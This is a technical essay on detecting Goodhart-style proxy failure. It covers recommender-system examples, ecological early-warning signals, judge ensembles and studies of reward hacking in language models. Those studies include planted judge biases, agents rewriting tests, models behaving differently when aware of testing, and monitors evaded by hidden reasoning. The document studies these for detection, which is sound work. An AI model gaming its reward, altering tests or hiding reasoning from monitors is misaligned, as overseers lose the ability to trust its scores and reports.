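If every publisher adopts the same thumbnail trick, the top items may become equally mediocre. The spread then stays the same or narrows, as in the last two rows of the table. An alarm that responds only to rising variance would miss this, and the operators might mistake the narrower spread for an improvement. They also need to track average value and test for both increases and decreases in variance.

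### Rising variance as a warning in ecology

Ecologists have studied rising variance as a possible warning that a lake, fishery or other system is about to change abruptly. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) attributes the rise to "critical slowing down". Near some tipping points, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so their effects accumulate and variance increases.

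In a simple model, a share *a* of each deviation from equilibrium carries over to the next period, when a new random shock with variance σ² is added. The variance of the deviations is σ²/(1 − a²), so raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly quadruples it, even with no change in the size of the shocks. In a simulated fish population, heavier harvesting raised the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091 and the correlation between successive states from 0.76 to 0.90.

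*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) supports the theory with a lake experiment. Researchers gradually added top predators to one lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings criticised much of the other evidence because researchers often look for warnings in the records of systems already known to have collapsed. They simulated systems that changed state purely by chance and found that common warning statistics gave too many false positives. A run of shocks large enough to push a stable system over a threshold can itself look like a warning. Replicated experiments avoid this problem because researchers don't choose the cases by their outcome.

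A review of famous proxy failures would have the same bias. To estimate how often a wider spread precedes failure, analysts would also need records from proxies that kept working. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed collapses in experimental populations. An alarm set at one standard deviation gave more than 50% false positives. At two standard deviations, the false positive rate was about 10% and the true positive rate was at most 65%. If 5 of 100 monitored proxies were heading for failure, an alarm with those rates would correctly flag about three and wrongly flag nine or ten.

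Later work also casts doubt on a universal signal. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals but never have a critical transition. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), some systems recover faster as a transition approaches, so their variance falls. *From patterns to predictions* (Boettiger and Hastings) argues that researchers should study the transitions of particular systems, since truly generic signals are unlikely to exist.

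The closest parallel to a failing proxy is what Scheffer and colleagues call "flickering", when shocks move a system back and forth between two states. The system's record then shows higher variance, skewness and sometimes two clusters, and a mixture of earned and exploited scores can show the same pattern. Critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from shocks, is a poor parallel. The recommender's residual variance compares different items at one time, and an item rated once has no equilibrium to recover towards. A wider spread may therefore reveal harm that some items are already causing, but the ecological theory gives no reason to expect a sudden collapse.

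### Disagreement among judges

When labels are scarce, a team can score the same answers with several reward models or language-model judges and watch how much they disagree. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measures this by the standard deviation of the models' scores for an answer, and argues that a system trained on their average score soon finds answers that some of the models, but not all, score too highly. The paper also correlates disagreement with a measure of reward hacking during training. A high correlation would be weak evidence, though, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

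Afrin and Shihab divide each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the scores reduces the judge-specific errors but not the shared error. Once consistent differences in how the judges score particular prompts are removed, disagreement depends only on the judge-specific errors, so it doesn't measure the shared error.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. If each judge's error has variance 1, their errors have an average correlation of about 0.56. The average score then has an error variance of 0.67, compared with 0.25 for four independent judges. The judges' disagreement, measured as the variance of the four scores around their average, is about 0.33. If the variance of the shared error doubled, the average score's error variance would rise to 1.22, but disagreement would stay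 at 0.33.

The scores alone can't distinguish a bias shared by every judge from a real difference in quality. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better and the judges were right. Telling these cases apart requires outside labels or an assumption about the judges.

Using another judge as the outside check may not help. Afrin and Shihab compared two reserved judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A noisy check also adds its own error to every judge's apparent error, and this added error looks exactly like one the judges share. Two independent checks can remove this effect on average, but guaranteeing a limit on the remaining error requires much more data. With 80 pairs of answers, the safety margin was about 0.61,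 while the estimated variance was only 0.017. Afrin and Shihab calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

Several judges can still be better than one. In a test with 32 candidate answers per problem, the average of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, though the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems. But in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the average score of four evaluators, including itself, eventually became less accurate while that score kept rising.

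Labeling can start with the answers on which the judges disagree most, although Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which this worked no better than choosing at random. Agreement among the judges is not evidence that the proxy is intact, so some of the labels should go to answers on which they agree.

### Measured tails of reward models

A related question in the theory of heavy-tailed error is how often reward models give extreme scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso measured this by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or word fragments) with each of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

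The researchers compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between each of the highest scores and a threshold. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate should level off as the threshold rises. Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier and a Hill estimate near 0.20 at some thresholds. The researchers judged them consistent with a light tail.

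Random samples rarely include the most extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 while moving the model far from its original behaviour. The results were consistent with light-tailed error, but the researchers measured the scores rather than the errors and could not search every possible sequence.

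*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily estimates of tail heaviness can mislead. Zhou studied toxicity scores for text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index, a measure of heaviness, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The scores also ran from 0 to 1 and piled up near 1, which made the tails look heavy, with indices between 0.9 and 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale and looked at the top 1%, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails.

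Zhou's formula gives a 95% margin of about ±0.15 for a tail index estimated from the top 1% of 16,000 scores. A sample as large as the 2024 one could therefore rule out a very heavy tail but not a mildly heavy one.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, applied a version of the Hill estimator to 1,024 answers for each of 500 prompts and found reward tails ranging from light to heavy. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because their reward has a maximum and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to it. Theoretical papers still differ in their assumptions, with *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) assuming heavy tails and *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) assuming normal ones. None of these papers measures the tail of the error itself, which would require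 reliable labels for many of the highest-scoring answers.

A proxy may be unsafe to optimise even if its error is light-tailed, because the error may depend on value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that strong optimisation eventually reduced value. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains the finding, because the features that give an answer an undeservedly high score may also make it worse.

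## Finding and testing a mechanism

If some feature of the top items gives them scores they don't deserve, an analyst can look for that feature directly. A mechanism is an identified process that raises the proxy without raising value. It can separate explanations that the statistics leave tied, because it makes predictions that noise does not:

1. Value falls short of the old line among cases with the feature, and stays on the line among the rest.
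2. The shortfall starts when the feature appears, at a date known from records other than the labels.
3. The shortfall grows as the system optimises harder.
4. Removing the feature restores the old relationship.

### Which cases are affected

Suppose 5% of all items have a misleading headline, which adds 2 points to an item's predicted engagement but doesn't change its value. Items of slightly below-average appeal can then score above 1.28, so misleading headlines appear on 29% of items above that score and 86% of those above 3. Among items scoring above 1.28, the slope of value on score drops from 0.70 to 0.19 and the correlation from 0.37 to 0.13. Mean value hardly rises between scores of 2 and 3.

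The table splits the items above 1.28 by headline. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which the headlines are harmless and something else has flattened the curve for every item.

| Items scoring above 1.28 | Average score | Value predicted by the old line | Value and slope if headlines are the mechanism | Value and slope if headlines are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading headline (71%) | 1.75 | 1.23 | 1.23, slope 0.70 | 0.92, slope 0.19 |
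| Misleading headline (29%) | 2.40 | 1.68 | 0.28, slope 0.70 | 1.04, slope 0.19 |
| All | 1.94 | 1.36 | 0.96, slope 0.19 | 0.96, slope 0.19 |

The bottom row is the same in both worlds, so the pooled average and slope can't tell them apart, but splitting the items by whether they have headlines can. If headlines are the mechanism, items that have them fall 1.40 below the old line while the others stay on it. About a dozen labels from each group would usually be enough to reveal a difference that large, even with the noisy labels from the earlier tables.

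The people who decide which headlines are misleading should not see the user ratings. Otherwise they may call a headline misleading because the item disappointed users, and a split on any feature labeled this way would appear to support the proposed mechanism.

Failures can also appear concentrated by chance. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, compared successive checkpoints of small language models, most of them trained against a learned reward. For each of 64 prompts, a step from one checkpoint to the next counted as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the score from a Claude judge fell. There were 127 such steps in total, and 38 prompts had two or more. Abahana concludes that the failures are localised to prompts, but about 39 prompts would have had two or more if each training setting had kept its rate of such steps and they had fallen on prompts at random.

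The judge gave scores from 1 to 10, and any fall larger than a hundred-millionth of a point counted. In the most aggressive setting, both scores changed at 120 steps. The reward rose at 63 of these and the judge's score fell at 64. If the two scores were unrelated, both would have happened together at about 34 steps, close to the 37 cases of "reward hacking" that Abahana found.

### When the effect starts

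The date should come from a source independent of the ratings, such as release notes, contracts or the publishers' change logs. If the logs show that publishers got a new headline-writing tool in March, the operators can test for a break in March alone instead of searching the whole record. In Wied and colleagues' test, which searches the whole record, a change halfway through has to reach about 2.7 standard errors to count as significant, but 1.96 is enough when the date is fixed in advance.

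Staggered adoption dates make for an even better test. If some publishers adopted the tool in March and others in July, each group's ratings should fall below the old line in the month that group adopted it. A reworded survey or an influx of new users would usually affect both groups at once.

### Whether it grows with optimisation

A growing share of items with the feature is poor evidence for the mechanism, because any feature that predicts engagement, even a harmless one, becomes more common as selection tightens. More usefully, the mechanism predicts that the average shortfall in value from the old line grows as selection tightens. In the example, the shortfall is 0.40 for items scoring above 1.28, 0.75 above 2 and 1.20 above 3, while items without misleading headlines have none at any threshold. Operators can test this by randomly assigning groups of users to stricter and looser rankings,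 so that the level of selection doesn't change along with the season or the survey.

When researchers optimise a language model, they often vary a penalty for departing from the starting model. Abahana found the highest share of reward-hacking steps with no penalty, at 14.5%. The share fell to 7.4% and then 0.8% as the penalty increased, but rose to 9.4% at the largest penalty. This is weak evidence that reward hacking falls as the penalty grows. The penalty mostly changed how often the scores moved at all. Among the steps in which both scores moved, 31% counted as reward hacking with no penalty and 34% with the largest. If the two scores were unrelated, those shares would be about 28% and 29%.

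Time since the reward model's last update is another measure of pressure. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fixed reward model's errors grow as the language model it scores keeps changing. The language model can then raise its score through length, markdown formatting, certain phrases or emojis. If that is the mechanism, updating the reward model should shrink the shortfall. Huang and colleagues updated theirs throughout training, using the language model's internal states, and the win rate on a standard chat benchmark rose by 5.2% to 8.0%. With answer length controlled for, the rise was 2.9% to 6.1%, so longer answers may account for part of the gain.

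### Removing the feature

The split table shows only an association. Careless publishers might write misleading headlines and also produce worse items, in which case honest headlines would not bring the items back to the old line. To test this, the operators can choose half of the flagged items at random, rewrite their headlines, and measure both scores and ratings again.

| What the headline does | Score after rewriting | Value after rewriting |
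|---|---|---|
| Raises the score and nothing else | Falls | Unchanged |
| Accompanies another fault that raises the score | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Helps people find items they will like | Falls | Falls |
| Raises the score and annoys readers | Falls | Rises |

In the example, the average score of the rewritten items falls from 2.40 to 0.40. The old line predicts a value of 0.28 at that score, which is the value these items had all along.

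Random choice matters because the operators usually step in after an unusually bad month. Ratings that were low partly by chance will recover anyway, and without random choice the operators would credit the new headlines for the recovery.

A new headline also changes who opens the item. An honest one attracts fewer people, but they are more interested in the subject and will rate the same article higher. The operators can avoid this bias by surveying a random sample of everyone who was shown the item, or by asking a panel to read it under one headline or the other. To detect a change of 0.3 in value, they need about 140 items in each half.

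Small experiments of this kind are often inconclusive. Abahana tried subtracting the reward model's uncertainty from the reward, on the theory that training exploits answers whose reward scores are uncertain. The share of reward-hacking steps fell from 14.5% to 10.9%, but the 95% interval for the change ranged from a fall of 9.4 points to a rise of 2.3 points.

### Stress-testing a judge

When a language model acts as judge, researchers can alter an answer and score it again within seconds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the 2026 survey, describes a method by Shihab and colleagues called Evaluator Stress Tests, which does this during training:

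1. Take the answers that the model produces at a given checkpoint.
2. Make one version with different formatting and the same content, and another with the same formatting and worse content.
3. Score all the versions and compare how strongly the judge reacts to each kind of change.
4. Flag the checkpoint if its higher scores come mainly from features that have nothing to do with content.

Suppose we test a judge and find that bullet points add 0.8 to its score, while a serious factual error subtracts only 0.2. The judge is easy to exploit, but it may have been so from the start, and the test doesn't establish that the model has exploited it. For that, we also need to know how the model's answers changed during training. If the share with bullet points rose from 20% to 70%, the increase added 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the average score. If the average score rose by 1.0, the increase in bullet points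 explains 40% of the rise.

*RubricRobustness* focuses on content, testing graders that check answers against a list of expert-written criteria. It takes answers the grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. A sound grader should give the damaged versions lower scores.

It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. A language model asked to shorten an answer may also correct its grammar or soften its tone, and the judge's score will reflect all of these changes. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting each answer twice, with the second rewrite reversing the first. If nothing else had changed, the twice-rewritten answer would get the same score as the original.

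Suppose an answer scores 7.0, a shortened version scores 5.5, and the shortened version scores 6.6 after being lengthened again. The 0.4 difference between the original and the re-lengthened version is a side effect of rewriting. The 1.5 difference between the original and the shortened version includes this side effect. The 1.1 difference between the two rewritten versions is a fairer estimate of the effect of length if both carry similar side effects.

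### Holdout groups and comparison metrics

A holdout group is a small, random set of users for whom the system doesn't use the proxy to select items. Changes in the survey or the season affect these users as much as anyone else, so their results show what would have happened without optimisation.

Suppose a rewording of the survey lowers every rating by 0.3 in the same quarter that misleading headlines spread. For ordinary users, the average rating of items scoring above 1.28 falls from 1.23 to 0.66, a drop of 0.57. For holdout users, who see random items, the average falls from 0 to −0.30. The difference between the two drops is 0.27, which the rewording does not explain. With 400 ratings per group in each period, its standard error is about 0.09. The full effect of the headlines is 0.40, because the average score of these items also rose, and the old line relating value to score predicts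 0.13 more value from that rise.

Publishers write one headline for all users, so 5% of the random items shown to holdout users also have misleading headlines. If those headlines made items worse as well as raising their scores, ratings would fall in both groups, and the comparison would understate the damage. Using a whole language or region where the platform never ranks by engagement as the holdout would reduce this problem, though users there may differ in other ways.

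The operators can also use a comparison metric. If headlines caused the fall, ratings should hold steady for items that people reach without seeing a headline, such as the next episode of a series they follow. A fall in those ratings would suggest that the survey or the users had changed. Another check is to run the whole analysis on a feature that cannot matter, such as whether the headline has an even number of letters. If that feature appears to explain part of the fall, something is wrong with the method.

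A second judge's score is a common comparison metric for language models. Abahana added an OpenAI model with the same instructions as the Claude judge. In the most aggressive setting, the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions in 9.4% of steps, a large share compared with the 14.5% that counted as reward hacking. As with the ensembles in the previous section, agreement between the judges would not rule out a shared error.

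### Extremal, causal or adversarial

Once the operators know that value really does fall short at the top, they can ask which kind of failure in Garrabrant's taxonomy they are seeing, because the remedies and predictions differ for each kind.

| Kind of failure | Items that score high unaltered | Items that someone altered to score high | Where the failures cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal | Low value | Low value | Items unlike those used to build the proxy |
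| Causal | On the old line | Below the old line | Wherever an alteration changed the score but not the substance |
| Adversarial | On the old line | Below the old line | Among people who gain from high scores and know how to get them |

Garrabrant notes that causal failure goes away when we sample cases that already have a high proxy value instead of intervening to produce them, so we can use this to test for it. In the recommender, items without misleading headlines keep the old relationship between score and value even at very high scores. This is evidence against extremal failure and for one of the other two.

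The distinction is easy to blur. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example of causal failure in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. By Garrabrant's test, this should happen only if optimisation lengthens answers without making them more informative, because among answers a model writes anyway, the longer ones would still be better on average. The paper also predicts that causal failure would look like regressional failure in its data, so the shape of the curve would not distinguish the two.

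*Embedded Agency* describes ordinary cases as safe from extremal failure, so a natural check is to compare them with unusual cases that have the same proxy score. If items that resemble the proxy's original data still follow the old relationship between score and value, and unusual items don't, the result supports the extremal explanation. If the score isn't held fixed, the comparison only repeats the finding that high scorers do worse.

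Adversarial failure should follow the incentives and knowledge of particular people. If publishers are gaming the recommender, misleading headlines should be common among those paid by the click and rare among those paid a flat fee. These headlines should spread after publishers learn how the ranking works. If the platform changes the ranking formula, the tricks should change too, but only after publishers work out the new one. A platform that edits headlines with its own software, without meaning to deceive anyone, could cause the same loss of value, but none of these patterns would appear.

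The adversary can also be the model being trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside in 2022 because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes models that behave differently when they have cues about training or testing. It reports an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which telling a model that a scenario had no real-world consequences did not change how often it complied with harmful requests. But altering the internal activations associated with awareness of being tested raised the rate of misbehaviour by up to 20 percentage points. A test for adversarial failure needs to change the model's knowledge while keeping the task the same, as this kind of experiment does.

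### Where candidates come from

The operators need a candidate mechanism before they can test one. The survey sorts known exploits by what they target: surface features such as length and flattery, shortcuts in reasoning, the judge itself, and the surrounding environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it must pass. It also reviews ways to search for exploits.

| Method | What it examines | Main limit |
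|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting model | How far the outputs have shifted | Doesn't distinguish harmful shifts from useful ones |
| Regression of the score on features (SEAL) | How much each surface feature adds to the score | Covers only the features someone thought to include |
| Comparing groups of runs (TRACE) | Exploits that stand out beside honest attempts | Takes a lot of computation |
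| Reading the model's written reasoning | Stated plans to exploit the reward | Training against the monitor can teach the model to hide them |
| Reading the model's internal activations | Patterns associated with exploitation | Needs access to the model's internals |

Any feature that these methods find is a candidate mechanism. It still has to pass the four tests, because a feature can raise the score by adding real value.

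### Explanations found after the fact

People can usually find a plausible explanation for a fall in correlation that has already happened. Suppose the operators compare ratings across 20 unrelated features of the top items, none of which matters. There is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level, and someone will be able to explain why that feature would have caused the fall.

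The usual protection is to write the prediction down and then test it on new labels. For the headlines, the prediction might be that flagged items will average at least 0.7 below the old line and that the rest will average within 0.1 of it. Estimating the average for the unflagged items that precisely takes about 200 labels.

New labels should also come from new cases. Abahana trained a model to predict reward-hacking steps from earlier measurements, and it ranked a step that would be reward hacking above one that wouldn't 82% of the time. But the data was split randomly, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the training and test sets, and Abahana accepts that the result may not transfer to new ones. The predictors also included the judge's previous score, so regression to the mean could explain some of that accuracy. At the setting Abahana reports, about five out of six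 warnings were false.

A feature common among high-scoring answers may be there because it improves them. Long answers are often long because they contain more information, and cutting them at random would remove substance along with padding. A better experiment adds irrelevant text to some answers and relevant detail to others of the same length. If the judge rewards both equally while experts value only the detail, the judge is rewarding length itself.

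Several mechanisms can also act together, so the operators should estimate how much of the fall each one explains. Suppose top items average 0.60 below the old line. Misleading headlines affect 29% of them and lower the value of each affected item by 1.40, which accounts for about 0.40 of the fall, or about two thirds. The remaining 0.20 must have another cause and would persist if the operators fixed only the headlines.

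These shares don't always add up to the whole. If some items have both a misleading headline and purchased clicks, either trick may be enough to lift them into the top slice. Removing only one would then seem to have no effect, and the operators might wrongly rule it out. They can avoid this by randomly assigning items to have the first trick removed, the second, both, or neither.

Failing to find a mechanism is only weak evidence that the fall was noise. Suppose the operators think a real breakdown and noise are equally likely, and their search would find the mechanism of a real breakdown 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the probability of a real breakdown drops from 50% to 29%. If the search has only a 30% chance of success, the probability drops to 41%. A 30% chance may be more realistic for a new kind of exploit because, according to the survey, detectors built around known exploits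 can miss new ones entirely.

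## Training runs in which the true value is known

To find out how often a detector misses a real breakdown or reports a false one, someone has to know which proxies really broke down. The operators of a live system rarely know this, but researchers can arrange it in an experiment:

1. They choose a reference measure and treat it as the true value.
2. They build a proxy that resembles the reference but differs from it.
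3. They train a model to raise the proxy, and record both scores as training goes on.
4. They give a detector the records without the reference scores, then check its alarms against the reference.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton applied this design to language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges as the reference. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

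The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured how far optimisation had moved the outputs from their starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n sampling. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely follows these formulas:

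- d × (α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it wears off. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. If the peak is at d = 2, it is reached by picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of 1,000 still keeps 95% of the peak gain, and the gain does not disappear until about the best of 24 million. A breakdown of this shape is hard to detect when it starts because value hardly changes near the peak.

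The fall in gold score rules out regressional failure with independent, normally distributed noise. Heavy-tailed noise could still explain it, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton think extremal failure was mainly responsible. They also warn that their experiment does not capture differences between the gold model and what people really want, as when human judges prefer an answer that only looks right. Because reward models resemble one another, a proxy may track a gold model better than it would track what people want.

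Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to fit the proxy. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold score is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use, and p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this limit. In best-of-n sampling, K grows with the logarithm of n, so ten times as many comparisons support a choice among roughly ten times as many answers. A team that samples a hundred times as many answers without collecting new comparisons is therefore more likely to pass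 the peak.

When Aouad and colleagues raised M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, which is not a significant difference. Both curves imply that each further gain takes many more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the result with human preferences, and they selected or reweighted answers instead of training a language model against the proxy.

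### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

The gold score in those experiments changes smoothly, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that value can also drop suddenly. They wrote a true reward for each of four simulations, which covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and then built nine flawed proxies. Some proxies gave the wrong weight to part of the goal, and others measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the system.

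The researchers trained agents of increasing size on each proxy. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at some size. One of the four used a traffic simulation like Laidlaw and colleagues', again with average speed as the proxy. Small networks let the autonomous cars merge onto the highway, and only larger ones stopped them on the ramp. Anyone extrapolating from the small networks would have expected further improvement.

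Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a trained agent. It was usually lower than early in training but still strongly positive, even where the agent was doing harm. It was negative for only one proxy, in one of the four simulations. The correlation probably stayed positive elsewhere because some conditions, such as light traffic, improve both rewards whatever the agent does. The correlation among one agent's runs therefore doesn't show what happens to value when a more capable agent replaces it. It is also imprecise, since an estimate of 0.7 from 30 runs has a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.85.

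Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could identify harmful agents without seeing the true reward. Their detectors compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a harmful agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. Each of the three detectors in their main results scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. Even the higher scores are based on few agents. One task had seven harmful agents and three acceptable ones, so a reported score of 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly.

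### A judge with a planted bias

Real judges may have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time in a test environment called CHERRL.

A small language model, Qwen3-4B, learns to follow instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) or to answer health questions (HealthBench). A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. This "clean" score serves as the value G. The larger model also adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature, such as self-praise. The bonus is the discrepancy ξ, and training raises the total, M.

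Wang and colleagues planted four biases in each task, favouring particular words, a reassuring tone, self-praise or a fixed format. Six of the eight settings produced reward hacking. The tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench did not, perhaps because answers to those tasks rarely have these features, so the model had little chance to discover that they earned a bonus.

The researchers located the start of hacking in four steps:

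1. At each training step, calculate the average gap between the total score and the clean score.
2. Among answers with a total score of at least 0.99, calculate the share that have the planted feature.
3. Smooth both series over five steps, and find the first step at which both exceed chosen thresholds.
4. Repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds. The most common result is the onset, and the earliest and latest results give a range.

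| Task and planted bias | Onset (training step) | Range across thresholds | Best detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

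One table in the paper labels the HealthBench onset at step 460 as a bias towards particular words, but its other tables label it as self-praise.

The range for the format bias covers 142 steps, so hacking can start gradually even when researchers planted the cause. Qwen3-4B produced this format only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The requirement for a gap in scores guards against a selection effect. Suppose 5% of answers have the feature regardless of their quality, 10% of answers have a clean score of at least 0.99, and 40% have a clean score of at least 0.49. The bonus lifts mediocre answers with the feature into the high-scoring group, so about 17% of that group has the feature. This would pass the lowest threshold for the feature's share, 15%, before training had made the feature more common. But the average gap would be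 only 0.025, below the lowest threshold of 0.08.

Neither condition requires the clean score to fall. The average gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so the onset marks when exploitation became common, whether or not value had declined. In HealthBench tests, the original model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The models trained with the word and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2, respectively. Both missed much of the possible improvement but were no worse than the original model, so by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition they were not reward hacking on this test. The model trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1, which would count as reward hacking under either definition.

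Wang and colleagues also found that biases tended to spread sooner when the feature involved was more strongly associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. With six runs, a relationship this strong would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset of the HealthBench word bias from step 133 to step 70.

Training raises a total that includes the clean score, so the model can also exploit any natural biases in the clean judge. Both scores would then rise, and CHERRL would count the increase as real value. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. This average doesn't show whether the difference grew during training, as it would if the model were exploiting the clean judge.

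### Finding the onset in a training log

Wang and colleagues used the six hacked runs to test detectors that had access to the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the clean scores or bonuses. Their own detector is a language-model agent that compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut the model may be using, and measures how often it appears at different steps. It then searches more closely around the point where the shortcut starts to spread.

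The best version's errors totaled 120 steps over the six runs. The format run accounts for 82 of these, although its estimate of 383 is well inside that run's range. If we count only how far each estimate falls outside its run's range, the errors total 11 steps. A general coding agent using the same underlying model had total errors of 198 and 80 steps on the two measures, so the search procedure itself seems to help.

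Simpler monitors that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and judged each step separately, missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs. Giving them the total scores didn't help, probably because a reassuring closing sentence looks harmless unless one notices that it has spread across the answers. In an exploratory test, an agent that compared only the beginning and end of the VerInstruct word run correctly reported hacking, but put its onset at step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116.

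Every run in the comparison contained hacking, so a detector that always reported hacking would have missed nothing. The results therefore show how well a detector can date a failure, but not how often it would raise a false alarm. The two settings without hacking, and the runs without a planted bias, would have made useful controls. The detectors also read each log after training had finished, so the test doesn't show how soon they would have detected the problem during training.

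### Stopping when evaluation scores fall

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on simulated runs, both healthy and failing. The detector stops a run after two consecutive declines in the model's score on a separate evaluation, and keeps the best version of the model. They intended it for cloud platforms that train models for many customers and could save computing time by ending failed runs early.

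The simulated platform had 200 training jobs, and 80% of them used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a learned reward. In about 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training, then fell. In the rest it kept rising to the end. Evaluations took place after every 15% of training, each with an independent, normally distributed error.

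At the default noise level, EvalStop caught 99.3% of failing runs (its recall), and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were failing (its precision). The table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues changed the noise. The second column gives the number of yes-or-no questions that would produce each level of noise if the model answered half of them correctly.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Equivalent number of questions | Precision | Recall | Reported false alarm rate | Approximate rate among healthy RLHF runs |
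|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% | 11% |
| 0.08 | 39 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% | 18% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% | 22% |

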